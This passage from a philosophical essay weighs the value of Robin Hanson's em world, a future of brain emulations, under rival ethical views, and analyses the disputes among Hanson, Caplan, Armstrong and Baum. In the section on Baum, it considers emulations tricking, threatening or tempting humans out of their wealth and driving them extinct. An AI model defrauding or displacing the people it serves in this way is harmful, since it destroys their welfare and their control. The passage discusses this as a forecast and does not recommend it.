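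Cherishing something does not necessarily mean wanting more of it, so Frick's argument gives no reason to create 8 trillion emulations rather than 8 million. Finneron-Burns objects that because humans die, preserving humanity requires creating new people, just as preserving a forest requires planting new trees. But emulations need not age, and a community of them might sustain everything on Frick's list for a very long time without new members.

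A faithful emulation has every capacity that Frick mentions. Frick also imagines a case where each generation of biological humans starts from scratch and knows nothing of those before it. He thinks the species survives in that case but much of what we mean by humanity does not. Emulations would do better than those humans because they would remember the civilisation that built them.

Final value can also be understood in terms of conserving valuable things that already exist. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with G. A. Cohen among philosophers who stress this kind of conservation and count humanity as one of those things. Suppose a museum scans a painting, burns it and hangs a perfect copy in its place. Visitors enjoy the copy just as much, but many people would say the museum had destroyed something irreplaceable. Someone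 who values humanity this way could object to the mass-scanning world even if every emulation had all the capacities on the list. Emulations satisfy Frick if he values the capacities, but they may not if he values the particular species that has had them so far.

### A species in retirement

The retirement world keeps humanity alive, but perhaps not "in a flourishing state", as Frick wants. Finneron-Burns mentions people who depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence, and 8 billion rich retirees with nothing to do might be at some risk of this.

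Steve Fuller raised a similar worry in a review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson quoted and answered on his blog. Fuller found Hanson's picture relatively benign, because emulations descend from people and do not seem to lose their original humanity. But he pointed to how we treat other animals, even our closest primate relatives. Language let us set ourselves apart from the rest of nature, and emulations who had changed enough might find our needs as hard to understand as we find those of other primates. At best, he expected them to keep people in something like our sanctuaries for protected species. People there would suffer little pain, but might have no chance of the "feats of self-transcendence" that had produced emulations.

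Hanson replied that he had in mind retirees who share their financial, legal and political institutions with everyone else. Nobody would forbid biological people to do anything, but limited means would encourage them to live away from where emulations concentrate. He granted that with enough change, emulations could see humans more as we see animals, even if both could speak the same language.

Hanson's answer deals with the fences but only partly with the loss of purpose, because a retiree might get her 60 units from watching television all day. But people kept playing chess after computers began to beat them. Retirees could likewise go on painting, arguing and raising families even if emulations did these things better, and a species humanist could reasonably call that flourishing.

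How much the survival of the human species must be worth to change which world a person prefers depends on what else she values. Suppose she adds a bonus of *s* units to any world in which the species continues. If she otherwise adds up all welfare, she prefers the no-emulation world to the replacement world only when *s* is above 15,600 billion, which is 39 times the welfare of everyone now alive. If she otherwise counts only gains and losses to existing people, and believes that scanning preserves them, she prefers the no-emulation world to the mass-scanning world when *s* is above 80 billion, or 10 units for each existing person. Even the smallest bonus is enough to make her prefer the retirement world to the mass-scanning world.

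### The goods in an emulated life

Humanists about goods worry about how a mind spends its time, whatever it runs on. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the classic statement of this worry, suggests that humour, love, games, art, dancing and parenthood were useful in our ancestors' circumstances but are not guaranteed to stay useful. If minds can copy themselves freely, those that drop such activities and work without pause may multiply faster than those that keep them. Some of these activities may have lasted because they are hard-to-fake signals of health or talent. But an employer who can test a mind directly, or check how a thousand copies of it have performed, doesn't need such signals. Bostrom thought that only worldwide coordination could reliably stop the process.

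Hanson's emulations are some way from this endpoint. Their twelve-hour working days leave some free time, though his methods of organising labour make leisure difficult to measure. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), an admiring essay on *The Age of Em*, describes an emulation who takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, which work for twenty-four hours and then stop permanently. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays and starts the day cheerful, yet 1,000 of every 1,001 days experienced are working days. These workers have plenty of leisure if its value lies in the memories it leaves, but none if its value lies in the experience itself. The second account seems better, because nobody would accept the memory of a holiday as a substitute for ever going on one.

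Love and friendship survive in Hanson's world, but in peculiar forms. In Alexander's illustration, a man who wants to ask a woman out can look up how often copies of her have accepted copies of him, and their copies can advise them on the quarrels that lie ahead. This leaves the couple less to discover for themselves, though it might also prevent much misery. Work can separate couples more than it does now, because emulations that run at very different speeds cannot hold a conversation. Hanson also thinks many of the most productive emulations might accept adjustments that suppress sexual desire, with effects comparable to castration. Alexander expects this to happen almost immediately, since some existing drugs already suppress desire.

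Of the things humanists value, raising children fares worst, because employers who can copy trained adults don't need anyone to raise new ones. Most emulations would remember being a child, and some would remember raising one, but few would raise a child as emulations. The society would lose childhood and parenthood, and with them a regular supply of new people who did not start as copies of someone else.

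Skill is a point in Hanson's favour. A surgeon or mathematician who loves her work might find more of what makes her life valuable among equally gifted colleagues in an em world than in most jobs today. Virtual reality could supply concerts, beautiful rooms and games to anyone with free time. But art and play would mostly have to fit around work, and ems who gave them too much time would lose out to competitors.

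Hanson and Alexander disagree most about free choice. Hanson relies on finding people who already want to work hard. Alexander asks what happens when employers can alter a mind cheaply and restore it from a backup if something goes wrong. They could apply the equivalent of a powerful stimulant to exactly the right regions of the brain, so that workers' minds could not wander. They could also control the circuits that produce pleasure and motivation. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least want to be elsewhere.

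Alexander imagines this process ending in an economy with no people in it, an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. Companies run by algorithms make batteries for trucks that carry ore to other companies run by algorithms. The economy grows and may even spread into space, but nobody benefits. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this economy and an em world that made full use of the alterations he describes.

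Hanson moves rather quickly from what employers could do to what they would do. A mind fixed on its task might draft contracts very well but fail to notice that the client needs a different contract, so the most profitable workers may have to keep some freedom of thought. But Hanson assumes light regulation, so profitability would be almost the only safeguard, and it would protect only the human traits that make workers more profitable.

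### Whose standards?

Hanson thinks his emulations are still human in every important way. He expects them to differ from us about as much as we differ from farmers, or as farmers differed from the foragers before them. Foragers might have been appalled by farmers, and farmers by us. He concedes that readers who reject the emulation future may be right that doing so keeps them true to their core values.

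In *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, uses Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* to consider how people might judge an emulation future. She notes that much of what Huxley meant as a warning, including mass consumerism and drugs for happiness, has become commonplace, and that most people today would still choose the present over the 1930s. She thinks a similar shift in attitudes would probably make emulations look like a step forward. But she also has reservations. She describes humanity as pushed to the sidelines and possibly to extinction, and asks whether we want this future or are merely drifting into it.

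Alexander uses the same novel, *Brave New World*, against Hanson. Its society also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, yet readers are right to find something missing. He criticizes people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value. He says they imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls the outrage at a science-fiction story about a prosperous future in which rape was legal. Anyone who would object to that society already accepts that later values can be worse. Alexander admits that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he wants to defend them anyway.

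Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, has a less defiant answer to the charge of provincialism. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that anyone who calls a change an improvement is using some standard, and that humans have to use one they hold. The wish for strange and wonderful future minds is a human value, which a machine built to make paperclips would not share. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings whose lives he could never understand, as long as their values descend from ours in the right way.

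This suggests asking why the emulations' values changed, which the comparison with foragers and farmers leaves out. Many people gave up a belief in slavery because of arguments they could recognise as good, often from principles they already held. If emulations gave up music for similar reasons, a humanist about goods should at least listen to them. But if employers stopped copying musicians, music could disappear without anyone changing their mind, and the fact that the survivors didn't miss it would not be evidence that they were right.

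### When one good goes missing

Yudkowsky's essay also claims that value is fragile, meaning that a future could preserve almost everything we care about but become worthless by losing one thing. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind feels as if it is making discoveries and helping a friend, but it never discovers anything and has no friend. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so it cannot enjoy them. The article *Complexity of value* compares losing one value to dialling one wrong digit in a friend's ten-digit telephone number, which will not reach somebody 90 per cent like the friend.

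His subject was artificial minds that might not inherit our values. A faithful emulation starts with all of them, including boredom, so an em world would pass his test at first. But selection and editing might then remove one good after another, and how much each loss matters depends on how the goods combine.

We can score six goods from 0 (absent) to 1 (as plentiful as in a good life today). One rule averages the scores, so a shortage of one good lowers the overall score by at most 1/6. Another multiplies them, so the overall score is 0 if any good is absent. The scores below are guesses for Hanson's world and for two ways it could get worse.

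| Future | Love | Play | Art | Children | Leisure | Free choice | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good life today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanson's em world | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.037 |
| The same without children | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The same without love or play | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |

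If we average the scores for each human good, Hanson's world keeps nearly two-thirds of what is good in human life, and losing its few remaining children makes little difference. Multiplying the scores instead puts the loss at 96 per cent already, and at 100 per cent once those children are gone.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) favour something close to the second rule for the future as a whole. They suggest treating its value as the product of many factors, which would make very good futures rare even among those that do well on most factors. A future full of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, might lose almost all its value on one theory of wellbeing and be close to ideal on another. The rule becomes more severe as factors are added. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of them, an average future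 might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. A civilisation that scored 0.8 on each of 200 factors would have an overall score about that low.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define such scores by comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Anyone who scores Hanson's em world at 0.037 must therefore prefer a 4 per cent chance of a full human life for everyone, and a 96 per cent chance of extinction, to getting the em world for certain. Very few humanists would take that gamble, and those who refuse it should conclude that they do not believe in multiplying these six scores.

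The product also depends on how finely we divide the list. If we count music, painting and literature separately, at 0.8 each, the product for Hanson's world falls from 0.037 to 0.024, although nothing in that world has changed. The average also depends on how we divide the list, but it rises, from 0.63 to about 0.68.

It seems more sensible to multiply only by things without which the others are worthless. Consciousness is a good candidate, since love and music are hard to value if nobody experiences them. Some variety may be another. Alexander describes a surgeon whose employer lets her sleep for one night, copies her once she is rested, and starts every later shift from that copy. She resembles Yudkowsky's mind that repeats a single experience, except that her patients differ. Children do not belong in this group. A convent has none, and nobody thinks this makes its friendship and music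 worthless, although a civilisation without children has lost more than a convent has.

Humanists also need a way to combine the scores of different lives. If they add them, 8 trillion emulations that each score 0.037 total about 300 billion, while 8 billion full human lives that each score 1 total 8 billion. Even the harsh rule then favours the em world, unless an emulated life scores less than a thousandth of a full one. Humanists who find this absurd probably care more about what a typical life contains, or about which goods exist at all, than about the quantity of goods.

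### Where the two views reverse each other

The test worlds specify welfare but not what people do with their time. Suppose that in the mass-scanning world everyone works short hours, and the emulations fall in love, bring up emulated children and put on plays, but no biological humans are left. A humanist about goods would find almost nothing to object to. A species humanist would still see the loss of biological humans as a catastrophe that the emulations' way of life cannot make up for.

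Now suppose that competition in the retirement world has removed play and love from the emulations' lives, but they still enjoy solving problems and so keep their 2 units of welfare each. The biological retirees live as people always have, which satisfies the species humanist. A humanist about goods who looks at typical lives judges this world a disaster, because the retirees are only one mind in 1,001. The two humanists rank the two worlds in opposite order, although the total welfare is identical.

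She might judge this future less severely if she only wanted human goods to exist somewhere, as someone might be satisfied that a few hundred people still speak an endangered language. The retirees would then be valuable as the last to have romance and play pointless games. Those goods would disappear with them, so she would have to care about their safety almost as much as the species humanist does.

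Politics would divide the two kinds of humanist in a similar way. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if digital minds had full voting rights, their faster growth would soon give them most of the votes, and that this could be a disaster on views that find something distinctively important in human values. Faithful emulations would vote according to human values, so a humanist about goods has little reason to fear their majority until selection or editing has changed them. A species humanist has reason to fear it from the start, and would want a constitution that guaranteed land and an income to biological people. The humanist about goods would care more about a law that gave every emulation free evenings and the right to raise a child.

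## How writers on the em world reached opposite verdicts

The test worlds hold the facts fixed, so two people who rank them differently must have different values. Writers on the em world have seldom agreed on the facts first, so they could reach opposite verdicts even with similar values. One who calls it a great gain and another who calls it a disaster may expect different things to happen to people now alive, disagree about whether emulations feel anything, or be comparing the em world with different alternatives.

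### A test for disputes

Four questions help to locate a disagreement:

1. What does each writer expect to happen, above all to people already alive?
2. Does each writer think that emulations are conscious?
3. With what alternative does each writer compare the em world?
4. What does each writer value?

The test is to replace one writer's forecast, view of consciousness or benchmark with the other's and work out the verdict again. If the new verdict matches the other writer's, that difference is enough to explain the dispute. Any disagreement that remains after all three match comes from values.

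Suppose two officials both hold the simple person-affecting view. One expects the retirement world, a moderate gain on that view, and the other expects the replacement world, a disaster. They would vote on opposite sides of bills about emulation, and an observer could easily think their values differ. But if they expected the same future, they would vote the same way.

The test is harder to apply when a verdict has more than one support. An official who expects emulations to be miserable and also expects them to rob humanity will still oppose the em world if she gives up only one of these beliefs, so it helps to change the answers together as well as one at a time. Two people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Both may welcome the retirement world, one for the sake of existing people and the other for the sake of the new lives, and discover their difference only when somebody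 describes the replacement world.

### Hanson's two arguments

Hanson has favoured a future of emulations for decades, but his arguments for it have appealed to different values. His 1994 essay was partly about the voters and politicians who might try to ban uploads. He wanted somebody to tell them that allowing uploads and copying would make it possible "to make almost everyone better off". People's ability to work would lose much of its market value, but the total value of capital, including land, company shares and the uploads' own skills, would rise. Someone with a typical mixture of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, would gain more from her investments than she lost in wages. He advised politicians, if voters forced them to act, to tax uploads and copies and give the money to people who lost out, rather than ban the technology.

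This argument is person-affecting because it rests on gains to people who already exist, and it would be just as strong if the uploads felt nothing. Hanson admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. A total utilitarian would find that hard to justify, because the money would probably do more good for a poor copy than for a rich retiree.

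The essay shows only that nearly everyone could gain, not that they would. Suppose 6 billion people own enough shares to rise from 50 units of welfare to 80, while 2 billion own nothing, find no work and fall from 50 to zero. The first group gains 180 billion units and the second loses 100 billion, so the combined welfare of existing people rises by 80 billion, as it does in the retirement world, even though a quarter of them starve. Hanson acknowledged that political systems have often failed to find deals that leave everyone better off.

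Hanson gave a different reason in his online debate with Armstrong. When another participant pressed him to compare an upload future with life now, he answered that this was not a realistic choice. If one imagined it anyway, he said, emulations would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist in any case, with a similar quality of life, and that sounded good to him. If the humans' quality of life stays much the same, the person-affecting score is about zero, and the whole improvement comes from the new lives. Because existing people lose nothing in this comparison, the remark does not show whether Hanson would let new lives outweigh a loss to them.

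### The book's own evaluation

In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks whether readers should want an em world to replace their own, and answers that it depends on their criteria. People who care only about the near future will rate the em era at zero however it goes. Those who care mainly about the very distant future will care about the em era only for its influence on later ages, which the book does not cover. For everyone else, he starts with the standard that most people seem to use when they talk about distant futures. In a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, people judged possible societies of 2050 mainly by how warm and moral their inhabitants would be, and cared little about pleasure, wealth, freedom or disease.

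In Hanson's summary of the chapter, the em world does well by this standard. It also does well by "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living", because productive people are happier.

Neither standard gives much weight to what happens to people now alive. A society's warmth depends on the character of whoever lives there, so the retirement and replacement worlds could score the same if their emulations were equally kind. Hanson also suggests that people emphasise warmth partly to show respect for social norms. If he is right, the warmth standard may reflect what people like to be heard saying more than which futures are good.

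Counting the creatures who find their lives worth living is cruder than adding up welfare. The retirement world has 8,008 billion of them and the replacement world has 8,000 billion, so losing all existing people lowers the count by 0.1 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for total welfare. The count also treats a tormented life as zero rather than as something bad. The phrase about lives worth living may only be shorthand, but taken literally it favours the em world more than total utilitarianism does.

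Hanson's book also discusses whether emulations deserve charity more than people living today. The Bayesian Investor blog's review finds two possible arguments there. One is that emulations deserve help because they are poor, which the reviewer rejects because most of them would be comfortable. The other is that donations could increase the number of happy emulations, which on a basic utilitarian view might do more good than giving to today's poor. The reviewer thinks this second argument deserves more respect and a more detailed analysis. Hanson uses the same reasoning in his reply in the Armstrong debate. A person-affecting theorist would reject it because it diverts help from existing people to create new ones.

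Hanson does not insist that everyone share his priorities. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares critics of the em world to parents who consider disowning a son because he refuses to fight for his country or works for a cigarette company. He says such parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is a core value for them, or only an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. If a critic has studied the lives of emulations and still wants to disown them, Hanson writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

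### Hanson's ratings and Caplan's horror

In June 2016, on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson gave 2 to the Earth as it is, 5 to the Age of Em as the book describes it, and 4.9 to the Age of Em if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year. Caplan replied in another Econlib post that Hanson was treating imminent human extinction as a minor cost of progress. If robots did wipe out humanity, he wrote, it would be the worst event in history, and even "an infinite population of ems" would do nothing to make up for it.

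The disagreement looks like one between a total utilitarian and someone who cares about human beings, and the ratings fit the pattern a total view would produce. Reaching the em stage adds 3 points, and the extinction of biological humans subtracts 0.1, about 3 per cent of the gain. In the test worlds, moving from the no-emulation world to the retirement world adds 16,080 billion units, and losing existing people subtracts 480 billion, also about 3 per cent. The close match is a coincidence, because the test figures are illustrative. But a person-affecting score could not follow this pattern, because it falls from plus 80 billion to minus 400 billion when existing people are lost.

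Hanson objected in the comments that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge. His arithmetic is right. If 3 points represent 16,080 billion units, 0.1 represents 536 billion, which is more than all the future welfare that everyone now alive would have in the no-emulation world. So the small drop does not show that he thinks extinction trivial. But his preference for 4.9 over 2 does show that he thinks other things can make up for extinction, which Caplan denies.

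The benchmark complicates the comparison because Hanson gave his 2 to a future in which humans continue until they naturally die out and neither emulations nor any other artificial intelligence ever appears, rather than to the Earth as it is. He took the question about extinction as a sign that Caplan wanted him to add up the value of the entire future.

Hanson's 5 also covers more than the em era, because he said that reaching this stage gives "decent chances to continue further". The em era would be short, and Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson expects a civilisation based on artificial intelligence to follow it. Someone who saw no value in the em era could still rate it 5 if they thought it led to a 50 per cent chance of the best possible future, rated 10, and a 50 per cent chance of the worst, rated 0. For that person, 4.9 might mean that losing biological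 humans lowers the chance of the best future to 49 per cent, perhaps because they were a useful reserve in case the emulations failed. The rating would then not measure how bad the deaths are in themselves. Hanson's remark about trillions of good lives makes this unlikely to be his own view, but the ratings alone don't rule it out.

Caplan's question about extinction also combines two losses, the early deaths of existing people and the end of the species. Two readers suggested cases that would separate them. One asked how terrible it would be if everybody woke up tomorrow inside computers, mentally unchanged and with cheap robot bodies. This is close to the mass-scanning world, where the species ends but people may survive. The other pointed out that emulations could probably make human sperm and egg cells and bring the species back whenever they liked. The more of the disaster Caplan thought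 this would undo, the more he would be defending the species rather than the people who had died.

### What if Caplan thought emulations were conscious?

If emulations feel nothing, someone could agree with Caplan's remark about an infinite population without favoring humans. Caplan thinks emulations "wouldn't really be conscious anyway" and would feel no more pain than paper does in a shredder. A total utilitarian who was certain of this would assign zero total welfare to 8 trillion emulations, or any larger number. The no-emulation world would then be better by 400 billion units, because the replacement world would contain working machines but nobody who could feel anything.

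The same belief explains why Caplan can approve of a future in which he expects a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves with little human personality. Their creators would choose docile people to copy, and could find out exactly how much a worker can do by running a few dozen copies under threat of death. He calls this a great outcome because humans would be "fabulously rich and safe". If the emulations were conscious, the same events would be among the worst anyone has imagined, and Caplan seems to accept this. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he writes that the lives of conscious emulations would be "hard, if not hellish".

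Hanson and Caplan both give a favourable verdict on the em world as the book describes it, with biological humans alive and rich. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan denies that these humans are marginalised. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, he argues, nobody would call them marginalised merely because they never ran a company. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson explains that he chose such words because people at his talks complained about humans no longer being at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the em world for a while. Those listeners cared about something that a sum of welfare leaves out, and neither economist seems to share their concern.

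Some of the factual disputes between Hanson and Caplan have little effect on their verdicts. Hanson's book uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy. Caplan gives this at most a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations are invented, and would be amazed if they even doubled today's growth rate. But he says that increase would still be "awesome", so accepting Hanson's figure would only make him more enthusiastic. The risk that emulations might rob or kill humans matters much more to him, though he expects docile workers to pose no serious threat.

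Caplan's reply to Hanson suggests that Caplan might concede a good deal if he came to believe that emulations are conscious. He complains that Hanson loses interest in biological humans once trillions of emulations exist, and comments, "This makes sense if ems are literally conscious. Otherwise, not."

Caplan's use of the word "infinite" suggests otherwise. Suppose he gave a one-in-a-million chance that emulations are conscious and have 2 units of welfare each, and otherwise expected them to have none. If he added up expected welfare, 200 quadrillion emulations would balance the 400 billion units that existing people lose in the replacement world. To say that no number could do so, he must be completely certain that emulations feel nothing, or expect conscious ones to be miserable on average, or give humans an importance that no amount of other welfare can outweigh. Only the last is a difference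 in values, and his posts do not make clear whether he holds that view.

Hanson's reply to Caplan also conflates whether emulations are conscious with how much weight to give them. He said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think a creature must contain a lot of oxygen to be conscious or to matter morally. But horror at human extinction does not require any theory about atoms. A person-affecting theorist who is sure that emulations are conscious will still call the replacement world a disaster, because 8 billion people die in it.

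Caplan also thought that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knows, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile this "near-horror" with his "far-optimism". The terms come from a psychological theory that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. Someone can consistently grieve for their friends and believe that the world as a whole has improved. But Caplan's challenge is fair, because *Choices* itself suggests that abstract thinking helps people make a good impression when they talk about morality. That is a reason to be cautious about both calm and indignant judgments of a distant catastrophe.

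### Who counts as a descendant?

Caplan suspects that Hanson's values shape his book, although Hanson presents it as dealing only with facts. He estimates that about 2 per cent of the book concerns biological humans, and argues that an author who was really undecided about the minds of emulations would have given humans half. Hanson answers that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan finds this bizarre, because humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, and he wants to know how happy they are and how many children they have. He had already accused Hanson, in Econlib on the book's release day, of "stubbornly sidelining the welfare of the creatures his readers actually care about".

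Hanson and Caplan disagree partly over what "descendants" means. In his book, Hanson invites readers to picture the lives of their descendants, by which he mostly means emulations. Caplan says that he and almost everyone else use the word to mean biological humans. Hanson has since used family terms for artificial intelligence that isn't copied from a human brain, as in the title of his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023).

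A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that biologists use the term for offspring who inherit genes and, more importantly, that Hanson had not explained why anybody should care about descendants who don't. There is a strong case for calling an emulation a descendant, because it remembers a human childhood and has a human being's character. But the word suggests that we should feel about it roughly as parents feel about children, and a species humanist rejects that.

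### Armstrong and better lives

Armstrong and Hanson are closer to a real disagreement about values. When Hanson suggested that Armstrong must wish most animals and most people in history had never existed, Armstrong said he would prefer "that their lives were better, rather than there were more of them". Hanson also accused him of wanting to stop change so that people like him would stay in charge. Armstrong answered that he wanted plenty of change, towards more excitement, freedom and fun. He said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics, white people, himself or any copy of himself if it avoided a Malthusian future, in which population grows until most people live near subsistence.

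Armstrong's view is not person-affecting, because he asks for no special treatment for existing people and his complaint is about the lives of those still to come. His willingness to disappear doesn't prove this by itself, since a person-affecting theorist could sacrifice herself for other existing people. She would share his complaint if the new lives were bad. If they were slightly good, she would accept them as harmless and welcome the retirement world for the sake of the retirees, while Armstrong would still object that the new lives could have been better.

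He is not a species humanist either. He offers to give up practically any of his characteristics. His examples do not include being human, but he never appeals to biology. Emulations could have the excitement, freedom and fun he asks for, and a crowded planet of biological people with few choices would disappoint him as much as Hanson's economy does.

Armstrong's preference for quality over number resembles average utilitarianism. Suppose the same computers could run either 8 trillion emulations with 2 units of welfare each or 160 billion with 100 units each. Total welfare is 16 trillion units either way, so a total utilitarian is indifferent, while Armstrong and an average utilitarian both choose the smaller population. The two would probably disagree about a drug that raised all 8 trillion emulations to 100 units but left them with no choices to make. The average utilitarian would welcome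 it, but Armstrong lists a lack of individual choice among the things he most wants to avoid, which brings him closer to humanism about goods.

Another participant in the debate offered a way to reject the em world without condemning the past. He suggested that a moral theory has to guide decisions about the future but need not cover whether our ancestors should have existed. This removes the practical problem, since no decision can now change whether they existed, but it does not explain why a life of 2 units would be good in a medieval village and bad on a computer if the two lives feel equally worthwhile.

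Hanson and Armstrong also use different benchmarks. Hanson compares a world with emulations to one without them, and finds that emulations add good lives. Armstrong's benchmark is a future freer and more enjoyable than either. Hanson doubts that anyone can choose such a future. He thinks people overestimate their influence on big changes, and that at most we might bring an upload world about slightly sooner or with a more stable transition. This disagreement is factual, because it concerns which futures are attainable. If Hanson is right, Armstrong has to compare the em world with whatever else would happen. But agreeing on which futures are attainable would not end their dispute, because Armstrong would probably still choose the no-emulation world over 8 trillion lives at 2 units.

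Hanson told Armstrong that forecasting what happens with little regulation is the usual first step in judging possible regulations. Caplan's release-day post quotes a similar statement from Hanson's book, which looks first for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it". Such a forecast is compatible with any values. Armstrong, for example, could use it to design limits on copying.

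### Baum and the fate of humans

Baum, who studies global catastrophes, disagrees with Hanson first about what would happen. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, notes that in Hanson's account, people who own part of the em economy could keep substantial wealth, but everyone else is "likely to starve". He thinks this is too optimistic. If emulations are so much smarter than humans and want to make money, they could surely trick, threaten or tempt humans out of their property. He expects that humans would die out or, at best, barely survive on whatever the emulations left them.

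In *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less clever have usually kept their wealth. Retirees also control great wealth today, although they tend to be less powerful than workers physically, mentally and socially. He thinks humans should worry more about what comes after the em era. He makes a similar qualification in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, where he expects emulations to gather in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

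Hanson's examples show that more intelligent people do not automatically capture wealth, so Baum's "surely" is too strong. But the examples give only limited support to Hanson's forecast, because they all come from societies in which the clever and the less clever think at roughly the same speed, grow old, and have relatives in each other's group. A retiree whose adviser can spend a thousand subjective years planning a fraud during one calendar year is in a weaker position than any retiree today.

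Baum moves from these "dire prospects for humans" to doubting whether it would be good to create emulations. A total utilitarian would not take this step, because they prefer even the replacement world to one without emulations. Baum must also be giving special weight to existing people or to the human species, or doubting that emulations have good lives, but he does not say which in his review.

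Baum and Hanson disagree about what will happen to humans, but their verdicts would differ almost as much if both accepted Baum's forecast. Hanson's rating would fall only from 5 to 4.9 if he came to expect human extinction within a year. If Baum instead came to expect humans to live in comfort, his stated reason for doubt would disappear.

Baum and Hanson also disagree about whether Hanson's book takes sides. Baum calls it "pro-em", quoting its proposal to subsidise technologies that would speed the arrival of the em era, and considers this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". Hanson replies that he tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world and reviewed many ways of evaluating it neutrally. A subsidy to hasten the em era does seem to favour it, but there is one way to reconcile the proposal with neutrality. In 1994, Hanson argued that delay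 would make an upload transition more sudden and more unequal, because computers would be cheaper and more powerful by then. Someone who thought the em era inevitable could therefore favour an early one, even if she would rather it never came. That reasoning doesn't address Baum's question of whether there should be an em world at all.

The table sets out each writer's position. Hanson has three rows because his benchmark and his reasons changed from one occasion to another.

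| Writer | Benchmark | What is given weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 essay | A ban on uploads, or a delay | Gains to people already alive | Good, because almost everyone could be richer |
| Hanson, in the debate with Armstrong | Humanity continuing without emulations | Trillions of added lives worth living | Good |
| Hanson, 2016 ratings | A future without any artificial intelligence, rated 2 | The value of the entire future, including what follows the em era | 5, or 4.9 if biological humans die out within a year |
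| Caplan, 2016 | Human life as it is now | Biological humans; emulations only if they are conscious | Very good if humans stay rich and safe, and the worst event in history if they die out |
| Armstrong | A future with more freedom, excitement and fun | How good lives are, and how much choice people have | Bad enough to give up his own existence to avoid it |
| Baum, 2017 | A future in which nobody creates emulations | The fate of biological humans, for reasons he does not specify | Doubtful, and possibly dangerous to promote |

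## What surveys and experiments show about these values

Hanson begins his evaluation with the standard he thinks most people apply to distant futures, while Caplan says that readers care about biological humans. Surveys could test these claims, but no published study appears to have described an em world to people and asked them to judge it. Psychologists have instead asked about parts of the problem, such as extra happy lives, human extinction and the uploading of a single scientist.

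*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented the first nationally representative survey data on sentient artificial intelligence. The survey is closer to the question of emulated minds than most research, but we can't infer from someone's opinion of sentient machines in general how she would weigh 8 trillion emulated lives against the lives of people she knows.

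### Kind people in 2050

Hanson's evidence that people care mostly about warmth and morality comes from *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). In its eight studies, a total of 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after a change such as success against climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in its values, in conditions such as crime, inequality and technology, and in how warm, competent and moral its people would be. The researchers wanted to know which parts of these visions could drive political behaviour today.

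Caring about warmth is closer to humanism about goods than to total utilitarianism, because kindness is part of how people live together rather than an amount of welfare. But what moves people politically may differ from what they think makes a future good. Someone who expects legal marijuana to make her neighbours friendlier but not to affect disease will seem to care only about friendliness, even if she also cares about disease. None of the imagined changes involved population size or replacing humans, so participants never had to choose between a few kind humans and trillions of kind emulations.

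### Is it good to add a happy person?

Person-affecting theorists often say that most of us are neutral about creating happy people. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested this in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) by asking 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. Participants rated how adding one person would change that world, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone in extreme bliss and 3.08 for adding someone in extreme misery. These averages are about equally far from 4, so participants were not neutral about the happy person and did not give extra weight to the miserable one.

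Another experiment, with 369 Americans, showed the same pattern whether the world started empty or held 10 billion neutral people. Participants thought a blissful newcomer improved the empty world more (5.64) than the populated one (4.74). A total utilitarian would see the same gain in both. The difference makes more sense if people also care about the average, because a newcomer to an empty world alone determines its average welfare.

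These results may not support counting the new lives in an em world, because the newcomers in the studies were far happier than everyone else. In the retirement world, the newcomers are far less happy, with 2 units each alongside people with 60. Caviola and colleagues say they cannot tell how people would judge a newcomer whose happiness only matched the average or fell below it.

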